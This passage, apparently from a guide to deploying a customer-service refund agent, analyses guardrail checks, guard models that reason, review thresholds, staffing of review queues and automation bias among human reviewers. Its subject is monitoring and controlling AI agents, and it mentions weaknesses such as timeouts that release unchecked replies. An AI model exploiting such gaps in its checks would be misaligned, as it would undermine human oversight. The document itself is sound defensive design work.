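With the cascade, the retailer misses about four more bad replies but avoids more than 300 false blocks, which looks like an excellent trade. The real reduction in false blocks would probably be smaller. The slow check may also tend to flag the good replies that the quick check flags, so its false-block rate on them could be well above 3.6%. At 20%, it would block 181 good replies, still about half as many as without the cascade. The greater danger is a quick check that looks for the wrong errors, because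 the slow check never reads the replies that the quick one releases.

### Why do five good checks block so many replies?

In a cascade, two checks must both object before the harness blocks a reply. Many companies instead run several separate checks and let any one of them block it. If each check *i* wrongly stops a share *f*<sub>i</sub> of good replies and the errors are independent, the combined false-block rate is

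$$1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

If their errors are independent, five checks that each wrongly stop 1% of good replies will together stop 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, of them. The retailer would wrongly stop about 485 good replies a day, compared with 99 for one check. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each check would have to wrongly stop only about 0.2% of good replies.

Similar checks often wrongly block the same replies, so their combined false-block rate is probably below 4.9%. But they also tend to miss the same bad replies, so the retailer gains little from having five. It should measure the combined false-block rate on its own traffic before adding a sixth.

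False blocks can also add more delay than the checks themselves. If the harness regenerates each blocked reply and this takes four seconds, a false-block rate of 4.9% adds about 0.2 seconds to the average good reply, twice the average delay of the whole cascade. The affected customers wait the full four seconds.

### Should a check reason before it decides?

Some guards write out an analysis before giving a verdict. This takes far longer than writing a single token, as Uber's guardrail does to meet its target of less than 100 ms. Whether the analysis improves the verdict may depend on what the guard has to judge, and three recent guards judge rather different things. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) presents CoLaGuard. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026)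 presents AdaGuard, developed by researchers at the American bank Capital One.

| Guard | Text it judges | Rules it applies | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Requests and replies | Fixed harm categories | None |
| CoLaGuard | Requests and replies | Fixed harm categories | Six internal steps, with no written analysis |
| AdaGuard | User messages | Policies supplied with each message | Written, but only for policies it predicts will be hard |

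LeanGuard is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and assigns a label instead of writing an answer. It has 395 million parameters and reads up to 512 tokens. Its average F1 on public tests was 82.9, against 82.1 for GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning guard about three times its size. Na estimates that LeanGuard uses about 100 times less computation, based on the size of the models and the number of tokens they process. This is not a measured difference in delay.

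The two guards differ in more than reasoning, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether reasoning helps. Na therefore trained the same language model twice on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once with only the labels. Both versions had an average F1 of 81.4. In another test, regenerating a reasoning guard's analysis changed its verdict in only 5% of cases, which suggests that the verdict was usually determined before the guard generated the analysis.

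Another of Na's results may be more useful to a company that can tolerate very few false blocks. With the false-block rate set at 1%, the encoder caught only 44.8% of harmful texts, despite its F1 of 83, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. If those rates applied at the retailer, either guard would stop 99 good replies a day, but the encoder would catch 45 of the 100 bad ones and the reasoning guard 10.

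Sai and colleagues are more favourable to reasoning. They first train CoLaGuard to write out its analysis, then gradually replace the written steps with internal calculations. The result matches the written version's accuracy at a fraction of the delay:

| Guard | Average F1 | Delay per query | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B, written reasoning | 83.8 | 4,408 ms | 289 |
| CoLaGuard 8B, internal steps | 83.8 | 342 ms | 13 |
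| Llama Guard 3, no reasoning | 75.6 | 111 ms | 4 |

Much of the eight-point gap between CoLaGuard and Llama Guard 3 may come from training data, although Sai and colleagues attribute it to Llama Guard 3's lack of reasoning. CoLaGuard, GuardReasoner and LeanGuard were all trained on the same collection of about 127,000 examples, and Llama Guard 3 was not. LeanGuard did well without any reasoning. CoLaGuard's internal steps do seem to help somewhat, since its score fell to 80.9 when the researchers removed all six. But a model trained to rely on those steps would probably do worse without them than one that never had them, so the drop may overstate how much they help.

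For fixed harm categories, then, a retailer has little reason to pay for written reasoning. Company policies might be different, because a guard may have to combine several conditions before it can judge a message. Na also expects reasoning to help more with rules of that kind. Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested this with policies that AdaGuard had not seen in training, and compared it with several other models:

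| Guard and mode | F1 on unseen policies | Average delay | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 s | 116 |
| AdaGuard, selective reasoning | 88.2 | 7.45 s | 669 |
| AdaGuard, full reasoning | 88.2 | 11.55 s | 1,069 |
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.34 s | 58 |
| DynaGuard, full reasoning | 79.4 | 6.73 s | 151 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.12 s | 199 |
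| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning | 77.7 | 62.97 s | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model | 88.8 | 3.91 s | 121 |

AdaGuard scored as well with selective reasoning as with full reasoning, and wrote 37% fewer tokens. But selective reasoning scored only 1.6 points higher than no reasoning and took almost five seconds longer. DynaGuard gained nothing from reasoning, and OpenAI's model did much worse when it reasoned at length. Gemma 4 had the highest score in the table and took about half as long as AdaGuard with selective reasoning. It needs more memory, but a retailer that can afford to run it might do better with a larger model than with longer reasoning.

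Reasoning helps more in difficult cases than the average suggests. Before the last stage of AdaGuard's training, reasoning raised F1 on hard policies by 7 to 9 points and made little difference on easy ones. Towards the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts to which AdaGuard applied it, but changed about 17% from right to wrong. This modest net gain supports Kazemi Rad and colleagues' decision to use reasoning selectively.

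None of these tests measures whether reasoning helps a guard catch false promises. AdaGuard judged only what users wrote, and a language model generated its test policies. The retailer could test this by running one model with and without reasoning on a few hundred of its own labelled replies, including some that combine several rules, such as a faulty gift returned late. This would also measure the delay on the retailer's own hardware, which matters because the tables above come from different machines. On the phone, even a voice agent that answers in 1.4 seconds would take about four seconds with AdaGuard's fastest mode.

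### Which outputs deserve the wait?

A synchronous check is worth its delay if it prevents more loss than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that an output is bad, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *u* the share of that loss the retailer could recover if it found the error just after release. With *D* for the cost of making the customer wait and *B* for the cost of blocking a good output, the retailer should check before release when

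$$p(1-m)(1-u)L > D + (1-p)fB$$

The left side is the loss that only an earlier check can prevent. If the retailer could undo an error completely, *u* would be 1, and the retailer could run the same check after release at no extra risk. *L* should include harm to other people.

Suppose 1% of outputs of each kind are bad, the check has the usual miss rate of 10% and false-block rate of 3.6%, a wait costs 1p in lost goodwill, and a false block costs £2. The right side then comes to about 8p per output:

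| Output | Loss if the error stands | Share recoverable afterwards | Loss prevented by checking first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300 refund to another card | £300 | 10% | £2.43 | Check before release |
| Promise of a £40 refund | £40 | 50% | 18p | Check before release |
| Delivery update | £2 | 80% | 0.4p | Check after release |

These inputs are guesses, so a company should find out which of them could change the decision. About 7p of the 8p comes from false blocks, so the retailer would gain more from a more accurate check than from a faster one. The £40 promise would justify a check until waiting cost about 11p per reply. None of the experiments on delay estimated the cost of waiting in money, but the retailer could do so by delaying a random sample of replies by a second and counting how many more customers give up.

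At launch the retailer does not know *p* either, but it can calculate the value of *p* below which the check costs more than it saves. For the £40 promise, that value is about 0.45%, or one bad reply in 220. The retailer should keep the check until it has good evidence that its agent's rate is lower.

The following plan applies this to the refund agent. It assumes that code and quick checks take 20 ms, and a grounding check takes 800 ms:

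| Output | Check before release | Added delay | If the check times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Code confirms that the order is the customer's | 20 ms | Do not run the look-up |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card | Code checks the price and earlier refunds | 20 ms | Hold the refund and tell the customer |
| Larger refund, or another card | The same code, then an employee | 20 ms plus the wait for a person | Keep holding the refund |
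| Message about refunds, returns or guarantees | Quick check, then grounding check | 820 ms | Send a holding message, then escalate |
| Greeting or delivery update | Quick check, with a grounding check after release | 20 ms | Release only if the quick check has passed |

The checks now add 860 ms to the cracked-kettle request, compared with 2.4 seconds if the slow check ran at every step. The average delay per message will still be higher than in the earlier cascade, because most messages to a refund desk are about refunds. If half of the messages need the grounding check, the average delay is 420 ms.

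### How should the retailer handle a timeout?

A timeout is the point at which the harness stops waiting for a check. The average delay is a poor basis for setting it. In the cascade, a 500 ms limit is five times the average delay of 100 ms, but the 800 ms check would still time out on every reply sent to it. If the harness then released those replies, the day's 1,000 most suspicious replies would go out without completing that check.

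Even with a sensible limit, the replies that time out are probably not a random sample, because long replies and complicated policies take longer to check and give the agent more chances to be wrong. Suppose only 2% of replies time out, but they include 10 of the day's 100 bad ones. If the harness releases them, a check with a 10% miss rate stops 81 of the other 90, so the overall miss rate is 19%. The retailer should count replies released after a timeout as unchecked when it calculates coverage.

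Checks that generate few tokens are easier to schedule. Na points out that an encoder reads its input once and returns a verdict after a predictable time, while a guard model that generates about a hundred tokens can miss a deadline. His example is a robot that must act within a fixed interval, but a voice agent has a similar problem.

When a check on an important message is late, the harness can send a short holding message. In the experiment by Maslych and colleagues, a thinking gesture and phrases like "Hmm, let's see..." made the characters seem to respond faster at delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds. They did not significantly improve any other rating, and a loading icon with a sound did not significantly improve any rating. Like any fixed reply, the holding message has to be true, so "I'm checking our returns policy" is safer than "I'm processing your refund".

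The harness can retry the check once, but repeated attempts add work to a system that may already be overloaded. If the retry fails, an employee should take over. A verdict that arrives after release is still useful, because the retailer can correct a bad message before the customer acts on it. Before sending a reply it has held, the harness should confirm that the customer has not written again, since an approved answer to her earlier question may be wrong for her new one.

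## Which outputs should a person review, and how many reviewers does that take?

The retailer's guardrail stops 446 replies a day, of which 356 are good, and an employee has to separate the good ones from the bad while customers wait. At three minutes per reply, this takes about 22 hours a day, whereas reading all 10,000 replies would take 500. The retailer therefore needs a rule for choosing which replies a person reads, and enough reviewers to read them before customers give up.

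### What can a person still prevent?

An employee can approve an output before the harness releases it, review it soon after release, or take over the whole conversation:

| Kind of review | What it can still prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The false promise or wrong payment itself | The customer's wait |
| Review soon after release | Decisions the customer has not yet made, and repeats of the error | The customer reading the message, or an irreversible action |
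| Handing over the conversation | The agent's later errors in that conversation | Anything the agent has already promised or done |

Suppose the agent drafts a message wrongly telling a customer that she can keep her cracked kettle. If a reviewer checks the message before release and rejects it, she never sees it. A reviewer who reads it ten minutes after release may still correct it before she throws the kettle away. If an employee takes over only when she complains, the shop has to honour the promise or withdraw it.

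A person should approve a large refund before the agent issues it, because reviewing it afterward is no substitute. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking permission only after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a fixed rule can pause an action for approval. The agent can also request a review when it is unsure, as can supervising software that detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

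Sometimes the agent needs only one fact from a person. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent sends an employee a question with a fixed set of answers, and uses a default answer if nobody replies in time. This takes less work than a full review, but the default has to be safe. In this example, the agent should by default leave both orders active and ask the customer which one to cancel.

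An agent also needs a rule for when to hand a conversation to a person. A rule that looks for the word "human" would transfer a customer who writes "I don't need a human, just my refund". *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a language model can propose a handover, but ordinary code controls whether it happens. The code counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, and resets both counts when the subject changes. A retailer could use such counts to guarantee a transfer after a customer's second request for a person.

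### How well can software tell when a customer needs a person?

The best recent evidence from a large company comes from NatWest, a British bank. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks customers about suspicious payments and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. A separate language model checks for reasons to end the chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable. When it finds one, it directs the customer to a more suitable channel, such as a specialist team's phone line.

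Precision and recall both exceeded 90% across the main handoff scenarios. The researchers measured both with a set of trigger phrases, so the results may not hold for a distressed customer who uses none of them.

Precision would also change in live use, where a smaller share of chats may need a handoff. If half of the test chats needed one (the paper does not report the share) and precision and recall were both exactly 90%, the system unnecessarily transferred 10% of the chats that didn't need a handoff. At the same rates, if only 50 of every 1,000 live chats needed one, the system would correctly transfer 45 customers and unnecessarily transfer 95, giving a precision of 32%.

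The paper's conclusion puts the guardrails' accuracy at 96–98%. The detailed results show over 98% for input checks on hate speech and prompt injection, and over 95% for output checks on invented content. For the output checks, the researchers used customer messages paired with representative good and bad replies. Even at 98% accuracy, a guardrail would misclassify 200 of the retailer's 10,000 daily replies.

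The triage results also come from tests. Language models simulated customers in about 3,000 cases, using transcripts of real phone calls. With GPT-5, the agent classified these cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. The average improvement was 16.0% when the bank's experts tested the agent by chatting with it. The simulated customers may have been easier to classify, but the two tests may also have used different models. Atreya and colleagues call the agent "deployed" but publish no results from live traffic, so nobody outside the bank can tell how often it fails to transfer a real customer.

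### How does a system decide which cases to pass on?

Selective classification lets a system answer when it is confident and abstain when it is not. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, combine a classifier *f* with a selection function *g*. For a case *x*, *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system uses the classifier's answer and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers describe the result:

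$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here *y* is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The system decides a share φ of cases itself, and *R* is its error rate on those cases. When φ is higher, people see fewer cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv call φ "coverage", which is different from a guardrail's coverage, the share of cases it checks.

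Their method starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled examples. It searches for a threshold on the score that keeps *R* below a chosen target with high probability, while letting the system decide as many cases as possible. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories, with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target of 1%, the system decided 79% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.9% of those. With a target of 5%, it decided 96%.

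Removing the last few errors can therefore take a lot of reviewers' time. If the retailer's system passed 21% of replies to reviewers, the same share that the picture classifier passed on at the 1% target, they would have about 2,100 replies a day to read, or 107 hours of work. The statistical guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. It would no longer apply if, for example, a courier strike brought questions that the labelled set did not contain.

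Abstaining is only useful if the person who gets the case can do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", which takes this into account. In its example, a model is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment, but the doctor who would receive its uncertain cases is even worse. The model should make the prediction itself, even when it is uncertain. Earlier methods ignore who receives the case, which is equivalent to assuming that the person performs equally well on every case.

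The best rule is simple when all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system should pass on a case *x* when

$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \leq P(M = Y \mid x)$$

where *Y* is the correct answer and *M* is the expert's. The left side is the chance that the system's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. They also show that it can pay to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, because the classifier can then concentrate on cases the expert finds hard.

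An experienced clerk at the retailer is probably more reliable than the agent on whether the shop accepts late returns in early January. She may be less reliable on which descaling fluid suits a particular coffee machine, so passing her that question could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The evidence for learning to defer is limited because Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers, as real decisions were hard to obtain. A new retailer also has no record of which cases its reviewers get right. It could start with a simple table of results by topic and send product questions to someone who knows the products.

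### When is a review worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, *L* the loss if the error stands, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*, because the reviewer misses some errors and the retailer always pays for her time. The review is worthwhile when

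$$p\,r\,L > c \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose an error costs £200 and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. A review takes three minutes, which costs £1.20 at £24 an hour, and the delay costs another 30p, for a total of £1.50. The break-even probability is 1.50/(0.8 × 200), or about 0.94%, so the retailer should review an output if the chance that it is bad is greater than about one in 107.

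*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right. The agent should then act alone only if its probability of being correct is at least one minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. With these figures, the threshold is 99.25%, or an error probability of 0.75%. The reviewer's 20% miss rate raises the break-even error probability to 0.94%.

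The size of the loss changes the decision far more. In the retailer's first example, about 20% of flagged replies are bad, compared with 0.1% of the replies that the guardrail releases:

| Loss if the error stands | Break-even probability | Review a flagged reply? | Review a released reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 94% | No | No |
| £40 | 4.7% | Yes | No |
| £200 | 0.94% | Yes | No |
| £2,000 | 0.09% | Yes | Barely |

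A flagged delivery update that could cost £2 is not worth three minutes of an employee's time. The harness can instead send a fixed reply or have the agent rewrite the update. If a review after release could recover only half of a £40 loss, the break-even probability doubles to 9.4%.

The formula slightly favours review because it leaves out good replies that a reviewer wrongly rejects. It also leaves out what the retailer learns from review, which favours releasing replies unreviewed. At launch, the retailer doesn't know that only 0.1% of the released replies are bad, and it needs random audits to find out.

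### Why must the score be calibrated?

A threshold of 0.94% makes sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the replies that score 2% are bad.

Suppose a guardrail gives each of 1,000 replies a score of 0.5%, but 2% of them are bad and each error costs £200. The retailer releases them all because 0.5% is below the threshold. Reviewing them would have cost £1,500 and prevented £3,200 of losses. If the guardrail instead scores them at 2% when only 0.2% are bad, the retailer spends £1,500 on reviews that prevent £320 of losses.

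DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any consistent bias of this kind raises the expected cost. They also tested eight language models on recorded decisions about hotel bookings, loans, films and online comments. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

The models also differed in how accurate they were when they began to act more often than escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91%. A retailer that replaced one model with the other could see a large change in the size of its review queue, even if the agent's replies were equally good.

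Telling a model how much errors and escalations cost does not reliably make it choose correctly between acting and escalating. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, the share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model could also reason at length. Further training raised it to nearly 100% when the prompts included an accuracy figure for each case. Without that figure, which a refund agent does not get with a customer's message, the share was about 84%.

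The retailer can calibrate a guardrail by grouping labelled replies by score and counting the bad ones in each group. This takes many labels when errors are rare. For example, the retailer needs about 1,500 labelled replies in a group to measure a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point. The sample must also include replies that the guardrail would have released, because otherwise the retailer can't count the bad replies that received low scores.

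Geifman and El-Yaniv's method works without true probabilities. It needs only a score that ranks cases well, because it uses the labelled examples to find the threshold. But the retailer then has to choose an acceptable error rate and cannot put the score into the cost formula.

### How many reviewers does the queue need?

The retailer gets 446 flags over 12 hours, or about 37 an hour. A reviewer who takes three minutes per flag can handle 20 an hour, so one reviewer would finish 240 flags by the end of the day and leave 206. Two can handle 40 an hour, which is more than the average arrival rate, but flags would still wait too long.

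Call centres have the same problem, and they commonly use the Erlang C formula to solve it. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, give the formula in terms of the number of staff *N* and the offered load *R*, which is the arrival rate λ divided by the rate μ at which one person works. At the retailer, *R* is 37.2/20, or 1.86. The probability that a new flag has to wait is

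$$C(N,R) = \frac{\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-R/N}}{\displaystyle\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\frac{R^m}{m!} + \dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-R/N}}$$

and the mean wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{C(N,R)}{N\mu - \lambda}$$

The denominator is the reviewers' spare capacity. With two reviewers it is less than three flags an hour, so the queue recovers very slowly whenever several flags arrive together:

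| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Flags that wait | Mean wait | Flags that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 90% | 19 minutes | 71% |
| 3 | 62% | 38% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 4 | 46% | 14% | 12 seconds | 0.4% |

A third reviewer reduces the mean wait by 18 minutes, and a fourth by less than one minute, so three seems sensible on an ordinary day. The three reviewers are idle 38% of the time, but that idle time keeps the wait short, so it isn't a good reason for a manager to remove one.

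The result for two reviewers is also sensitive to review time. If the average review takes three and a half minutes instead of three, they can handle only 34 flags an hour, and the queue grows all day.

The formula assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that reviewers take flags in order of arrival. It also assumes that the queue has settled into a stable pattern and that no flag leaves it before being reviewed. With exponential review times, many reviews are short and a few are long. If the mean were three minutes, about 5% of reviews would take more than nine.

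Call centres handle daily peaks by applying the formula separately to each half-hour or hour, and the retailer should do the same. If a third of its flags arrive in the two hours after people finish work, that is 74 flags an hour, and three reviewers can handle only 60.

Customers also hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else. *Erlang Model Evaluation* notes that Erlang C therefore tends to overestimate the staff needed, and concludes that Erlang A, a version that allows for customers leaving, may underestimate it. Allowing for customers who leave matters less for a review queue, because an employee may still have to decide whether to pay a refund after the customer closes the chat.

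Keeping three reviewers on duty for 12 hours takes 36 working hours, and Gans and colleagues explain that managers have to add time for breaks, training and absence. If employees are available for 75% of their paid hours, the retailer pays for 48 hours, or six eight-hour shifts. At £24 an hour, labour then costs £2.58 per flag instead of £1.20. With 30p added for delay in both cases, the break-even probability rises from 0.94% to 1.8%. The retailer should use the higher figure to decide how many reviewers to employ, and the lower one to decide whether a reviewer who is already on duty and idle should read another reply.

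### What does a burst of flags do?

Flags often arrive together because they have a common cause, such as a courier strike or an error on the returns page. Suppose 100 arrive in one hour, after which the rate returns to normal. Ignoring random variation and any earlier backlog, the result is:

| Reviewers | Flags waiting after the hour | Wait for the last one | Time until the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|
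| 2 | 60 | 90 minutes | 21 hours |
| 3 | 40 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 15 minutes | 28 minutes |

With two reviewers, the backlog from one bad hour in the morning would last into the next day.

A worse agent also makes the average review longer. Reviewers could average three minutes by spending two minutes approving each of the 356 good replies and seven minutes correcting each of the 90 bad ones. If the agent's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the guardrail would stop 342 good replies and 450 bad ones. Flags would rise by 78%, but the work would almost triple, from about 22 to 64 hours, and the retailer would need at least six reviewers.

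### Should the threshold change with the queue?

*Queue & AI* (2026) points out that each extra minute spent checking one output delays every task waiting behind it, so reviewers with a long queue should be more selective about what they check.

At the retailer, each additional flag causes about eight minutes of delay in the long run with three reviewers, counting its own review and the extra wait for other customers. With two reviewers, it causes about five hours, spread over many customers. If eight minutes of delay costs 30p, five hours costs about £11.50. With two reviewers instead of three, the break-even probability for a £200 loss rises from 0.94% to about 8%. For a £40 loss it rises from 4.7% to 40%, so a flag that is right 20% of the time is no longer worth reviewing.

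In Wang and Rachev's mathematical model (*Operating Imperfect AI*, 2026), the best approach is to send fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more as the automatic system becomes less reliable. These responses conflict when a policy change causes the agent to make more errors and fills the queue. Beyond a certain combination of arrivals and errors, no threshold for sending cases to people can keep both the error rate and the queue under control. The company then has to add reviewers or reduce what the agent does.

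Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reach a similar conclusion about social media, where Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Their rule sends a post to human review only if the expected loss from trusting the AI exceeds the delay the post would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, their rule did much better than rules that ignored congestion.

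Both papers rely on models and simulations, and neither tests a refund desk. A changing threshold is also risky in practice, because if it rises automatically during a burst, the retailer releases more suspicious replies just when something may have gone wrong. The retailer could let the threshold rise for £40 promises and keep it fixed for large refunds, which can wait for review.

Hiring enough reviewers to read every output may not improve safety, because reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%.

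### Which flag should come first?

The order in which people review flagged outputs should depend on how soon a loss could happen as well as how large it could be. Reviewing flags in order of arrival is fair, but it treats a £300 refund and a delivery update alike. Sorting them only by possible loss ignores timing. The retailer can't lose the £300 while the harness is holding the refund, but a parcel due to leave the warehouse for a wrong address at five o'clock needs attention before five, even if it is worth only £60.

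It is better to order the review queue by how much harm a few more minutes of waiting would do. The retailer could put actions that will soon become irreversible first, then replies to customers waiting in a live chat, then held refunds, and finally low-value messages that it has already sent. Under heavy load, reviewers might never reach the last group, so each kind of flag also needs a limit on how long it can wait.

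*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, ties the time limit for review to the period in which an action can still be reversed. If no reviewer is free in time, the system blocks the action, which suits payments better than replies. With three reviewers and a five-minute limit, about 25 flagged replies a day would not be reviewed in time, and about 20 of them would be good replies. With two reviewers, about 315 would miss the limit. The retailer might instead send those customers a prewritten reply and answer by email later.

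A company can also limit how many cases enter the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap based on the available review time, with a separate route for the excess. The cap keeps reviewers from getting so many cases that they have to skim, but the other route also needs enough capacity, or a second queue will form there. For example, the retailer might call those customers back the next morning, provided its staff have time to make the calls.

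Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers, rather than approve cases faster. They also recommend tracking how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. A sudden fall in the time per case may be the earliest sign that reviewers have stopped reading.

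### What should the customer know while waiting?

The customer should know that a person is checking the answer, roughly how long this will take, and whether she can leave the chat. Under Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average wait equals the number of cases in the queue divided by the rate at which cases leave it. With 20 flags ahead of hers and three reviewers who together complete 60 an hour, she should expect to wait about 20 minutes. If the retailer lets urgent cases go first, it should also count the ones that will go ahead of hers and quote a longer time.

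A holding message must be true and must not suggest a result that the reviewer may reject. Offering to reply by email lets the customer do other things, and probably makes a 20-minute wait much less annoying than it would be in a silent chat window.

### What does a reviewer need to see?

A reviewer who sees only the draft is unlikely to find a false promise, for the same reason that a classifier is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to agents that write software, recommends listing the claims a reviewer has to establish and attaching evidence to each. This works well for a refund desk because the grounding check has already matched most claims with a policy or record, and the harness can show the reviewer each pair.

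The reviewer also needs the conversation, the completed tool calls, the reason for the flag and the time left. If she spends two minutes per case finding these, the average review takes five minutes instead of three, and even three reviewers will fall behind.

For expensive decisions, the same guide recommends asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the agent's recommendation. An employee who works out the refund from the order record is more likely to notice that the agent has proposed £400 instead of £40. This takes longer, so the retailer should reserve it for large refunds.

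The reviewer also needs the power to act on what she finds. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers should be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool and reverse actions where possible. If she sees the same false guarantee in five drafts, rejecting each draft won't correct the document the guarantee came from. She should be able to pause all replies about guarantees and know who is responsible for correcting that document.

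An employee who takes over a whole conversation also needs a summary, because reading 30 messages while a customer waits is slow. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a handover between shifts includes a summary of the task, its status, the next action, anything blocking it and the policies that apply. The next employee has to accept the handover before the system reassigns the task, so a customer's refund request is less likely to be lost when a shift ends.

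## How reliable are human reviewers under load?

We have assumed so far that reviewers catch 80% of the bad replies they read. At that rate, the retailer's reviewers approve 18 of the 90 bad replies that the guardrail stops each day, which is more than the 10 it misses. If they catch only half, 45 a day reach customers with an employee's approval. A company that treats every escalated reply as safe will count none of these as errors.

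*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### How often do people accept a wrong suggestion?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

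In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

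Some errors at a refund desk are easier to spot than others. Most reviewers should notice a £400 refund for a £40 kettle. A mistaken promise to take back a used coffee machine is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to remember or look up the rule on used goods. Most of the chatbot errors that Liu and colleagues found occurred in cases where a company policy applied.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Some participants may not have understood the rules on emissions. The retailer's employees should know its returns policy better, but a false promise does the same damage whether the reviewer trusted the agent too much or misread the rule.

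Other experiments did give people advice that contradicted the right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of 40 of them deliberately wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy:

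| Participants | When they saw the AI's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | With the scan | 79.7% of ratings correct with right suggestions, 19.8% with wrong ones |
| Very experienced radiologists | With the scan | 82.3% and 45.5% |
| Pathology experts | After their own estimate | Changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of assessments |
| General public | After their own answer | Followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases |
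| West Point cadets | After their own answer | Followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases |

People who had already given an answer seem much harder to mislead, but the rates are not directly comparable. The pathology figure is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, and the radiologists would have made some mistakes without any advice. Even so, when the pathology experts judged whether samples were above or below a 25% threshold, AI advice led them to change 38 right answers to wrong ones and correct only 29 wrong ones.

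### What happens in customer service?

The closest evidence to a refund desk comes from a four-week field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in early 2024, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The company gave 2,895 fairly new employees an assistant that diagnosed each customer's problem and proposed a solution, often for a return or refund. Employees could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

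The fifth of employees with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment used 40.4% of the assistant's suggestions when its diagnosis matched the problem the employee recorded at the end of the chat, and 37.0% when it didn't. For the highest-rated fifth, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Both groups took an average of six to eight seconds to decide.

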